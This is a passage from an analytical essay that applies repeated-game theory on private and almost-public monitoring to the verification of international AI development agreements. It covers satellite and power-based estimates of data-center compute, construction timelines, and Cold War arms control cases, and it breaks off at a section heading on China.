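The delayed rule supports one good outcome in one example, whereas a folk theorem for bounded-recall strategies would cover almost all mutually beneficial outcomes. Mailath and Morris announced such a theorem in their first paper on the subject, for almost-public and almost-perfect monitoring. The proof published in 2002 relied on a strategy they believed had bounded recall, but in 2006 they acknowledged that it didn't. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*,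 call the proof "fundamentally flawed". The error affects the folk theorem but not the result that strict bounded-recall equilibria survive.

Mailath and Olszewski also supplied a correct proof. Steady cooperation between two players is the easy case. If they can see each other's actions in the prisoner's dilemma, they can follow a rule of cooperating if both did the same thing last period and defecting otherwise. A player that cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 next period, so the rule works if δ is above 0.5.

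Other outcomes are harder to achieve with a short memory. Suppose the players take turns defecting, so that each gets 3 and −1 in alternate periods. If one deviates, both are supposed to defect for a while before resuming the cycle. But a player who remembers only a few periods may not be able to tell whether the punishment is over, and its rival can exploit this by choosing actions that look like part of the cycle.

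Mailath and Olszewski solve this by setting aside certain dates as announcement periods. On those dates, the players choose an agreed combination of actions if everyone has followed the cycle since the last announcement. If anyone has deviated, they choose the actions that are best for each player in a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both defect. A deviation mid-cycle also makes them switch to those actions immediately. The players therefore need to remember only the last announcement and what has happened since. No player can restart the cycle alone. Neither the length of memory the players need nor the required closeness of monitoring grows as they become more patient.

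All of this assumes that monitoring is almost perfect, so that each player nearly always knows what the other did. A state worried about hidden training runs does not know its rival's actions that reliably.

When reports are noisy, bounded recall can eliminate many equilibrium outcomes. Cole and Kocherlakota (2005) studied prisoner's dilemmas with imperfect public monitoring, restricting attention to strategies in which both players always choose the same action after the same reports. Grim trigger and the one-period rule both qualify. According to Mailath and Olszewski's summary, for some payoffs and probabilities the set of equilibrium outcomes collapses under bounded recall, while unlimited memory supports a larger set. This happens for any finite memory length.

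This can happen in the running example if q is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The one-period rule then deters cheating only if δ is above 0.769, but the states are willing to punish only if δ is below 0.667. No δ satisfies both, and adding a delay doesn't help. Grim trigger still works under public monitoring for any δ above 0.667. The one-period rule is possible only if p − q is greater than q − r, meaning that a state's cheating affects the report more when its rival is complying than when its rival is also cheating.

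Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, showed that this collapse is not inevitable. They proved a folk theorem for noisy public monitoring using strategies with finite memory, then extended it to monitoring that is private but almost public. Unlike Mailath and Olszewski's theorem, theirs does not require almost-perfect monitoring. The published version, *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?* (2009), calls Cole and Kocherlakota's finding an artefact of a further restriction they imposed. The 2006 draft attributes the finding to the requirement that both players always act alike, to signals that reveal too little about who did what, or to both.

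Their strategies alternate between two phases. In the long regular phase, the players follow a standard folk-theorem strategy. In the shorter phase that follows, they use their actions as a code for what each should receive next. They can then forget everything that happened before the message. They repeat each message so that it is likely to be read correctly despite the noise.

The theorem has several conditions:

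- Each combination of actions must produce its own distinct pattern of signals, one that no mixture of the others can reproduce. This requires at least as many possible signals as combinations of actions. The prisoner's dilemma has four combinations, so a report that says only "good" or "bad" is not enough.
- The players must all observe a random draw at the beginning of each period. Hörner and Olszewski don't know whether the theorem holds without it.
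- The players need longer memories as they become more patient. In their proof, the necessary length grows without limit as δ approaches 1.

With three or more players, the theorem under public monitoring covers almost every outcome that gives each player more than the others could force on it. The two-player version covers only outcomes that both players prefer to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and under private monitoring each player must strictly prefer its own action in that equilibrium. The coded messages cause this restriction. Neither player would willingly report that it is due for a low payoff, so each must be able to send a message that holds the other's payoff down. If both send that message, both must receive their lowest payoffs at once, and the proof can arrange this only by having them play the one-shot equilibrium.

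In the prisoner's dilemma used here, using the weaker version loses nothing, because mutual defection gives each state a payoff of 0, the lowest a rival can force on it.

Two governments could easily share a random draw, such as a published lottery result. The coded messages are harder to imagine in an AI agreement. Each state would have to exceed or respect the limits on scheduled dates to send the other a message, and both would have to read those actions correctly through noisy intelligence. Mailath and Olszewski object more generally that the players have to be exactly indifferent between several messages, so their strategies depend on fine details of the monitoring. The folk theorem may therefore show that good outcomes survive a small private element without showing that any fixed pattern of behavior does.

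### Strategies that do without shared beliefs

Belief-free equilibria are the randomised solution mentioned earlier, in which each player keeps its rival indifferent between cooperating and defecting. They don't require the signals to be almost public.

For example, suppose the two states rely on the secret reports described earlier, each right nine times in ten with independent errors. A cooperating state switches to punishing with probability k after a bad report, and a punishing state switches back with the same probability after a good one. If B cheats while A is cooperating, B gains 1 but raises the probability of a bad report from 0.1 to 0.9, which raises the chance that A switches to punishing by 0.8k. If B cooperates while A is punishing, B loses 1 but raises the chance that A switches back by the same amount. A single value of k can therefore make B indifferent between cheating and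 cooperating in both cases.

At δ = 0.9, that value is about 0.079, so each state should respond to roughly one bad report in thirteen. The average payoff is 1.875 per period, or 18.75 in total, which is higher than under any of the other rules at the same δ. False alarms reduce the payoff only slightly because most go unpunished.

The strategy works only if k is exactly right. If A punished 5 percent of bad reports, B would always prefer to cheat. If A punished 10 percent, B would always prefer to cooperate, even when it was supposed to be punishing A, so A could cheat without being punished. The correct value also depends on quantities that governments can only estimate. It would be about 0.10 if reports were right 85 percent of the time instead of 90, and about 0.18 if δ were 0.8 instead of 0.9. Since A is indifferent too, it gains nothing from getting k right.

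*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) finds that randomised strategies become more important as monitoring moves from perfect to public to private, but that they are hard to enforce if an equilibrium must hold when the discount factor changes. This requirement therefore rules out more when monitoring is worse.

Small differences in payoffs may also cause trouble. If each player has slight private reasons to prefer one action, it is no longer indifferent and chooses based on those reasons instead of at random. Mailath and Morris cite work by Bhaskar and van Damme suggesting that this change often eliminates equilibria that require players to randomise differently in situations worth the same to them. Players with very finely graded signals can avoid explicit randomisation by basing their actions on small details of each report, but those details must still lead them to take each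 action with the right frequency.

Belief-free strategies do not support a folk theorem for every game. Mailath and Morris report that Ely, Hörner and Olszewski showed this in 2005, and that Hörner and Olszewski then proved a general folk theorem for almost-perfect monitoring by varying the method. Sugaya's theorem, introduced earlier, is the most general of these results because it does not require monitoring to be almost perfect or almost public. However, its proof builds on the same approach and also relies on carefully calibrated randomisation.

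A folk theorem shows which outcomes are consistent with the players' incentives, but, as Mailath and Olszewski stress, it does not predict how anyone will behave. Two governments could write down the one-period rule or its delayed version and each check whether the other was following it, but they could hardly do the same with a rule to ignore twelve alarms in thirteen at random. The simpler rules, however, work only when each government can be confident that its rival has seen the same report.

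## When does a state know what its rival has seen?

In the examples so far, each period produced a single finding, good or bad. Two states that watch each other produce two findings, because A's satellites photograph B while B's photograph A. The states therefore need to agree on both how A's conduct looked and how B's conduct looked. Applying Mailath and Morris's model this way is again an inference.

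### An outcome in two parts

Each state observes only one part of the outcome. A has its own reading of B, but it must estimate how B has read A, and it can't work that out just from knowing what it did. Suppose A complies and B's analysts mistake a permitted building for a violation. B's version of the outcome is "A looked bad, B looked good". If A assumes it looked innocent, its version is "both looked good". B can't dismiss the alarm as uninterpretable, because a real violation would have produced the same alarm. So the monitoring is not almost public, however rare such mistakes are. To meet the condition on beliefs, A has to know which of its permitted buildings B will misread.

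A's doubts about the two parts add up. If A is 95 percent sure how it looked to B, and 95 percent sure that B has correctly worked out how B looked to A, A is only about 90 percent sure that the two versions match, assuming the doubts are independent.

The two-part outcome also affects which rules work. Suppose a complying state looks good to its rival with probability 0.95 and a cheating state with probability 0.5, independently of how the other looks. Under the one-period rule, both states now defect for a period if either looked bad. The probability that both look good is 0.9025 if both comply (p), 0.475 if one cheats (q) and 0.25 if both cheat (r). By the earlier formulas, the rule then works for any δ between 0.66 and 0.91. This includes δ = 0.9, where the states were previously too patient for the rule to work.

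More generally, if a complying state looks good with probability g and a cheating one with probability c, then p = g², q = gc and r = c². Since g is larger than c, p − q is larger than q − r, so the one-period rule works for some range of δ as long as the sensors are informative enough. It also follows that q is larger than r, the case in which grim trigger fails under almost-public monitoring.

### What makes a reading predictable

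Sources open to both governments are the simplest way to make the two versions match. If a commercial satellite company sells the same photograph to anyone, A can look at what B's analysts are looking at. But two governments can still interpret the same facts differently. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) gives the example of Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Everyone knew she had gone, but most Americans thought the visit fitted the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

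A government can also predict a secret sensor's reading if it knows roughly what the sensor covers. Other states can track a satellite's orbit, so A can usually work out when B's cameras will pass over a site, even though A never sees the pictures. Arms control treaties have protected this kind of observation. In the 1972 Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors used to check a rival's compliance (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *SALT I*).

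Two governments may still classify the same object differently, and agreed definitions help with this problem. The SALT II treaty, in the version on the Federation of American Scientists website, counts a land-based missile as intercontinental if its range exceeds 5,500 kilometers. The treaty gives this figure as the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed agreed statements and common understandings along with the treaty. Rules like these make it easier for a missile's owner to know how the other side will count it, even though they don't improve either side's cameras.

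The evidence can stay ambiguous. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, notes that American officials wanted systems that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. His simple model suggests that a more ambiguous system may be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. Almost-public monitoring depends more on the two sides resolving ambiguous cases the same way than on such cases being rare.

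### What makes it unpredictable

Secret sources make monitoring less public, and the state that has them often can't safely reveal what it knows. If an engineer in B secretly tells A about a hidden training run, confronting B with the details might expose the engineer. If A revealed an intercepted message, B would change its codes. So A may be unable to use its best evidence in any rule that both sides are supposed to follow.

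This is in tension with the usual advice on verifying AI agreements. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective because they have strong precedent and can check many kinds of claim. Those are good reasons to use them for detection, but a whistleblower's report makes the two governments' views of what happened differ more unless it reaches both of them, for example through a joint body.

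The observed state has secrets to protect as well. War on the Rocks summarises an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that access which reassures a rival about compliance can also reveal weaknesses for the rival to exploit in a later crisis or war. A state may therefore refuse open inspection that would give both sides the same information.

Almost-public monitoring requires both sides to be confident of a match, and deception can leave only the deceiver confident. *Disinformation*, an article on why the CIA could not verify an arms control agreement, describes a Soviet intelligence officer at the United Nations whom the FBI called Fedora. He offered to sell the FBI secrets but was working for the KGB all along. The KGB knew what he was passing on, so it could predict what the FBI would conclude from his reports. The FBI thought it had a secret source, so it would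 have put a low probability on the KGB knowing what it had concluded.

### Models of misunderstanding between states

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish misperception, in which a state misreads its rival's action, from misunderstanding, in which a state doesn't know how its rival has read its own action. In the language of repeated games, misunderstanding is private monitoring. They observe that the literature treating international cooperation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma has concentrated on public signals, and they call the neglect of misunderstanding a significant omission.

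In their main model, a "normal" state prefers peace as long as its rival is peaceful too, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. A "bad" state is always aggressive, and neither state knows which kind it faces. The states take turns moving first, and the second mover sometimes mistakes a peaceful action for an aggressive one.

If both states can see these mistakes, two normal states eventually settle into peace with probability 1. A state whose peaceful action was misread knows why its rival has turned aggressive, so it doesn't hold the aggression against the rival and stays peaceful until the rival reads its actions correctly.

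The result changes if the mistakes are private. Suppose each state starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the other is bad, and 5 percent of peaceful actions look aggressive. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas, if B misreads A's first action, B now thinks there is a 69 percent chance that A is bad, and acts aggressively. A can't tell whether B is bad, B misread A or A has misread B, so it raises its estimate that B is bad to 53 percent. If that is enough to make A aggressive, the two states remain in conflict forever, although both are normal and would prefer peace.

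Short memories also help end conflict here. If each state remembers only the last encounter, the fighting eventually stops, because the longer a mistake has had to occur, the less the fighting reveals about the rival. But another mistake soon restarts the conflict. Even as the error rate approaches zero, the share of time spent in conflict stays above zero, because each apparent act of aggression becomes stronger evidence of a bad rival and the resulting conflict lasts longer.

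*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state would break an agreement only if it believed another state was breaking it. If so, verification would not need to be perfect. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky's normal states have much the same preferences, and rare errors can still trap them in conflict if the errors are private. How good verification has to be may therefore depend on whether each side can recognise the other's mistakes.

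*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) extends this line of work to two groups whose members can send costly private reassurances. When a reassurance has a small chance of leaking, a single leak can lock the groups into peace if the reassurance succeeded or into distrust if it failed.

Other models come closer to arms control. In the deterrence game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study, only the defender watches the other side. It receives a noisy private signal of whether the attacker has moved, much as an inspector checks for violations. More frequent misreadings lead to more attacks and more retaliation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state receives signals about whether the other is arming, and an appendix extends the model to a case where both may arm. The connection between arms control and repeated games is older. According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's,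 Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns did some of the founding research under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1965 and 1968. Their players were uncertain about the game's payoffs rather than about what the other side had seen.

None of this work models intelligence on rival AI programs. The models that do cover AI leave out private monitoring in different ways. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state knows its own intentions and tries to signal that it would not abuse a decisive advantage, but neither state receives secret evidence of the other's past conduct. In Gan's model, evidence of cheating is public and truthful. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how hidden chips might be found under an agreement, but say they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

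### When both sides make the same mistake

Shared errors made the less accurate system in the earlier table the more public one. Two governments might share errors because they buy the same photographs, use the same software to classify buildings or learn the same list of suspicious features. Suppose A knows that B's analysts treat any remote site with a double fence as a missile base. If A builds a warehouse with a double fence at a remote site, it can foresee the false alarm and the punishment that follows.

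Both states still lose a period of cooperation to the false alarm, and people may also come to believe it. A government doesn't always know what a laboratory on its own territory has done, so A might investigate B's accusation using the same pictures and software, and confirm it. Suppose one site in ten is a real violation and each analysis is right nine times in ten. After one alarm, the chance of a violation is 50 percent. A second alarm raises it to 90 percent if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 50 percent if the second analysis repeats the mistakes of the first. So although shared errors can help two governments act together, a government that wants to know whether a violation occurred needs a source with different errors.

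### Four tests for an AI activity

An activity can support a rule based on almost-public monitoring only if it does well on four questions. These are inferences from the model, not an established checklist.

- Is it detectable? If cheating and compliance look the same from outside, the two states can agree perfectly and still deter nothing.
- Can the observed state predict the reading? It has to know how it looked, including when it looked guilty and was innocent.
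- Do both sides interpret the evidence alike? They need the same definition of a violation and the same threshold for calling one.
- How late does the reading arrive? The response has to come soon enough to take away what the violator gained, and both states have to assign the reading to the same period.

Research on AI verification mostly addresses detection. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a hidden facility must be for each method to miss it. Scher and Thiergart define a verification mechanism as something that gives one party more confidence that the other is complying. By either standard, verification can succeed without the observed party knowing what the observer has concluded.

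With the payoffs used throughout, suppose a violation is certain to be discovered after n periods, the violator cheats until then, and cooperation then ends for good. The violator gets 3 in each of the n periods and nothing later, while a state that complies gets 2 in every period. Cheating is unprofitable only if δⁿ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.9, the violation has to be discovered within ten periods.

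For AI, the deadline may also get shorter during a pause. In Gan's model, computing capacity keeps growing during a pause, so the later a follower secretly restarts its program, the faster it catches up with the leader. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower restarts at the beginning of the pause, but only 8.6 months if it restarts a year later. Evidence that takes ten months to appear would arrive in time in the first case but too late in the second.

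The dates also matter for coordination. Suppose A photographs a site in January but its analysts finish in March. Under the one-period rule, B must know whether to expect A's response in February or in April. A fixed reporting schedule would settle this, but it would make every response as slow as the slowest source.

### Missile silos

Fixed missile silos nearly pass all four tests. They are large and immobile, and digging one takes long enough for satellites to pass over many times. According to an official Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, the Soviet Union had its intercontinental missiles in 1,360 silos in the mid-1970s. The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of fixed launchers, and the two sides verified compliance by satellite rather than with inspectors on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty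 I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022).

The Soviet Union could predict most of what the United States would see, since it knew that the satellites existed and had promised not to impede them through deliberate concealment. But the promise did not require either side to change its current practices for construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a state that already covered its building sites could go on covering them. Another clause, in the Federation of American Scientists copy of the agreement, allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles and launchers. Digging at a missile field could therefore be legal or illegal, and a photograph alone didn't show which.

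Disagreements over interpretation caused the most trouble. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical account of Soviet compliance, covers a dispute over unusually designed silos. Both governments knew the silos were there, but they disagreed about whether they were extra missile launchers, which the agreement banned, or protected launch control centers, which it allowed. The United States eventually accepted that they were control centers. American officials had expected such disputes. According to a White House paper in the Ford Library, the United States proposed a forum for compliance questions in the second week of the negotiations, in 1969.

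The silo count also shows that an activity can pass the tests without being the one that matters most. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary, worried about the greater throw weight of Soviet missiles, the load they could carry, which a count of silos did not measure. The agreement's survival also does not prove that shared signals sustained it, because both sides had large arsenals that would have reduced the advantage from a few extra missiles.

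### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a large program in breach of it. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Soviet scientists spent decades on the work, and their products included anthrax that resisted several drugs. Most of the work took place inside laboratories. From above, a laboratory growing bacteria for weapons looks much like one growing them for vaccines, so satellite images were little help in distinguishing a violation from permitted research.

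Most of what the West learned came from people. A senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and began to reveal details, as the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) recounts. A defector is a less private source than a spy who stays in place, because the government he leaves can see that he has gone and guess what he knows. The defection and the American and British protests gave Soviet leaders good reason to think that the West knew something about the program, though they could still hope it didn't know everything. They rebuffed the protests and debated among themselves how to keep up the concealment.

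Moscow's beliefs about American programs were not shared knowledge either. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes an American deception in which Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general working for US intelligence, fed his own government false reports of a secret American biological weapons program. Lobster's *Cold War Stories* relays a similar account of Joseph Cassidy, a US Army sergeant whom the FBI steered toward a Soviet naval attaché in 1959. For two decades, Cassidy passed on false information meant to suggest a large American chemical weapons program. Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, said that this operation may have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal chemical and biological agents. The evidence for that effect is thin and second-hand. If it did happen, the Soviet Union was responding to a violation that the United States had invented, and American officials who didn't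 know about the deception would have had no way to interpret the response.

The evidence also came very late, since the defection happened 14 years after the convention took effect in 1975. With one-year periods and a δ of 0.9, a violator that expected to stay hidden for 14 years would have gained by cheating even if it was certain to be discovered at the end.

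## Do both sides see the same data centers and power use?

Satellites can monitor a large AI data center, much as they can a missile silo, because it occupies a fixed site, usually takes a year or more to build and needs outdoor equipment that shows up in photographs. Companies such as Vantor and Airbus sell satellite images, and the European Sentinel-2 satellite provides less detailed ones for free, so two governments can look at the same picture of a site. They may still disagree about how much computing the site holds or whether it breaks an agreement.

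### From a photograph to computing capacity

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps an open database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating power use, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to leave the building.

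Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the count into the amount of heat the equipment can remove. From that they work out the IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

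The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. A second formula turns power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server and network overhead)

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

Each step can introduce errors. Depending on how the operator runs the equipment, actual cooling capacity can be twice Epoch's estimate or half of it, though Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch estimated 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. At sites where Epoch could compare its result only with another estimate, the result was between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. But Epoch had adjusted its model to fit these reference cases,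 so the model may be less accurate on new sites. Epoch expects four in five of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentified equipment can cause bigger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power use at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center design can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

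Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a data center, so unless someone has disclosed the type, Epoch infers it from the owner's known chip purchases and the date the site opened. A wrong guess can greatly change the estimate of computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, rate Nvidia's B200 chip at about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 57,000 chips if each draws 1 kilowatt and overhead multiplies that by 1.74, a figure Epoch uses for some servers. That would be 144,000 H100-equivalents with the Nvidia chip but only 44,000 with the Huawei one.

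If a rule depends on both governments reaching the same verdict, a limit on power would therefore work better than a limit on computing capacity, and a limit on visible equipment would work better still. This and the other applications to agreements in this section are inferences from the theory.

Even a power limit would need a wider version of the gap described earlier. If every estimate were within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, a 100-megawatt limit would still work only if permitted sites stayed below about 71 megawatts and violations exceeded 140. Epoch estimates that one estimate in five would be further off than that. The site's owner might still be able to predict the error, because Epoch publishes its method and the owner could buy the same photograph, count the same fans and get the same wrong answer. The owner could not do this with an intelligence agency's secret method.

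### How small a site can analysts find?

The table gives the findings of Koopmanschap and Barten for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment outside | Can analysts find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
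| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not from the outside |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of space, but it stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building that size. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter shipping container.

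The 10-megawatt threshold comes from Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

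Recognising a data center in an image is also easier than searching a whole country for one. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), warns that analysts may be unable to identify even very large sites from imagery unless they already know the location.

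Concealment reduces confidence further. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they do not rule out hidden sites of that size.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has less than 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at about 1.1 million. That gap becomes less reassuring as better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Small sites can also add up to a large total.

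Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had placed only 15 percent of the world's AI chips in identified facilities. That figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), when the database covered 13 sites, all in the United States. By September 2026 the share had reached 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The fast rise suggests that the original figure depended more on how far Epoch had searched than on what satellites could find. The remaining chips are not necessarily hidden either, because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and, in the United States, those planned for less than about 100 megawatts.

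### Do both sides read a construction site alike?

Construction gives rivals early warning. In Epoch's 2025 announcement, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. If an agreement banned new sites above a certain size, a rival could photograph a violation before the site did any computing. The violator would have gained nothing by the time its rival responded, whereas the Soviet Union benefited from years of secret work on biological weapons.

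Exact dates are less certain. Epoch AI notes that its dates for the start of construction and for first power are approximate because high-resolution images are sporadic. At Huawei's campus in Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, one building was almost complete on May 12, 2026 and running on August 18, so it could have started at any point in those 14 weeks. Governments with their own satellites could narrow the range, but under a rule with monthly rounds, they would still need to agree on which month counted.

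Two observers can also look at the same photograph and disagree about how far construction has progressed. FAS compared satellite images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its developer, Khazna. In October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground, which matched the images. On April 21, 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. FAS suggests that the announcement may have been optimistic or timed for publicity, but also that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If two parties to an arms agreement understood such a term differently, one could think the other was lying.

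A bigger dispute arose in 2026, when SynMax, a satellite-image analysis company, concluded that several large American data centers would miss their deadlines by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a planned ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Oracle was to deliver for OpenAI in the second half of the year. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of development on only one. OpenAI and Oracle replied that work was on schedule. The images could not settle the dispute, because SynMax had to infer a finishing date from the usual pace of construction, while the companies knew their own plans.

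Analysts with no stake in a project also disagreed about how much capacity was being built. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate by Sightline Climate, a data firm, that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) disputed the widely repeated claim based on Sightline's data. Sightline had found about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, but a satellite model from SemiAnalysis, where the three analysts work, showed more than that for the two largest cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, so they had an interest in the argument. But their explanation is plausible: Sightline probably followed large public announcements, including many projects that no experienced analyst would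 have expected to open in 2026. Two governments could have the same kind of dispute unless they first agreed on a list of sites and on what counts as construction.

Rules are easier to apply when they cover things anyone can count. In Memphis, local permits allowed xAI 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data center. Aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025, which FAS calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The company could see the evidence against it and knew that everyone else had seen it too. The case is only loosely comparable to relations between states, because xAI also had to answer to American regulators.

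### Power draw

A count of cooling units shows roughly how much power a site could use, but not how much it is using. Epoch's overview of its database puts typical average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and FAS notes that analysts cannot tell how fast cooling-tower fans are turning. Two governments would therefore find a limit on capacity easier to apply in the same way than a limit on consumption.

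Utility records could show actual consumption. The host government can obtain them from its own electricity companies, but a rival would normally need the host's cooperation. Some utilities do publish useful details. In Memphis, the local utility labelled a satellite picture to show that one Colossus substation supplied 8 megawatts and another would supply 150. The FAS analyst inferred that a third substation of similar size would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's later announcement. Estimates based on the cooling equipment ranged more widely, from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

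Electricity use alone may not identify an AI data center. Most commercial buildings use much more power at some times of day, whereas a data center's load stays high and nearly flat. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads. A steady 10 megawatts could come from any of them. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. A photograph might rule out a smelter, but a cryptocurrency mine is harder to exclude because it is also a hall full of computers that need cooling. Smaller loads have more possible sources, including large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses at 1 megawatt and millions of American businesses at 100 kilowatts.

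Utility records are less complete when a data center gets power from on-site generation, as Colossus does from gas turbines. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Both sides can photograph turbines, which helps them form the same view, but a turbine count indicates capacity rather than use. They also have to agree on which turbines belong to which data center. Backup generators are also an uncertain guide to demand, because at some of the largest AI sites they cover much less than the peak.

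Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow an estimate. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources on power capacity, including reported figures and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

It is easier to judge whether a site is running than how much power it draws. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a thermal drone survey of a 50-megawatt building with a reported start date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling equipment was installed but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring. A rival state could not count on permission to fly a drone over a site, but satellites can also carry thermal cameras. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about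 3.5 meters across. FAS expects useful heat patterns to be visible at that resolution but leaves testing this to future research.

Ordinary satellite photographs sometimes show that a data center is operating. Moving fans can leave colored ghosts in the image, and water vapor may appear above cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) used both signs to judge when buildings had started up, and for one building it also cited cars parked outside. FAS considers vehicles a weak sign by themselves, since they show only that staff are probably there. Two governments would do better to agree in advance on how many signs they need to count a building as operating than to argue about each sign afterwards.

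### What a running site does not reveal

Both sides can often agree that a large data center exists and is running, but they usually cannot see who is using it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from cloud providers, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds that a site can run many workloads at once or serve several users, so its total capacity may not all be available for any single training run.

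An outside observer also cannot readily tell whether chips are training a new model or answering users' questions, because both activities use the same buildings and cooling equipment. Training produces distinctive traffic between chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that this traffic travels over the site's internal network and is not visible from outside.

The usefulness of construction and power evidence therefore depends on what an agreement restricts. If an agreement bans new training runs but allows companies to keep serving users, a running site would look the same whether it was training a model or serving users. The evidence would then fail the test of detectability, even if the two governments agreed on what they saw. It would be much more useful for an agreement that banned new sites above a certain size or required existing ones to shut down.

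A permitted site could also switch from serving users to training models without new construction. The rival state would then lose the early warning that makes large building projects good evidence.

### How well does this work in China?

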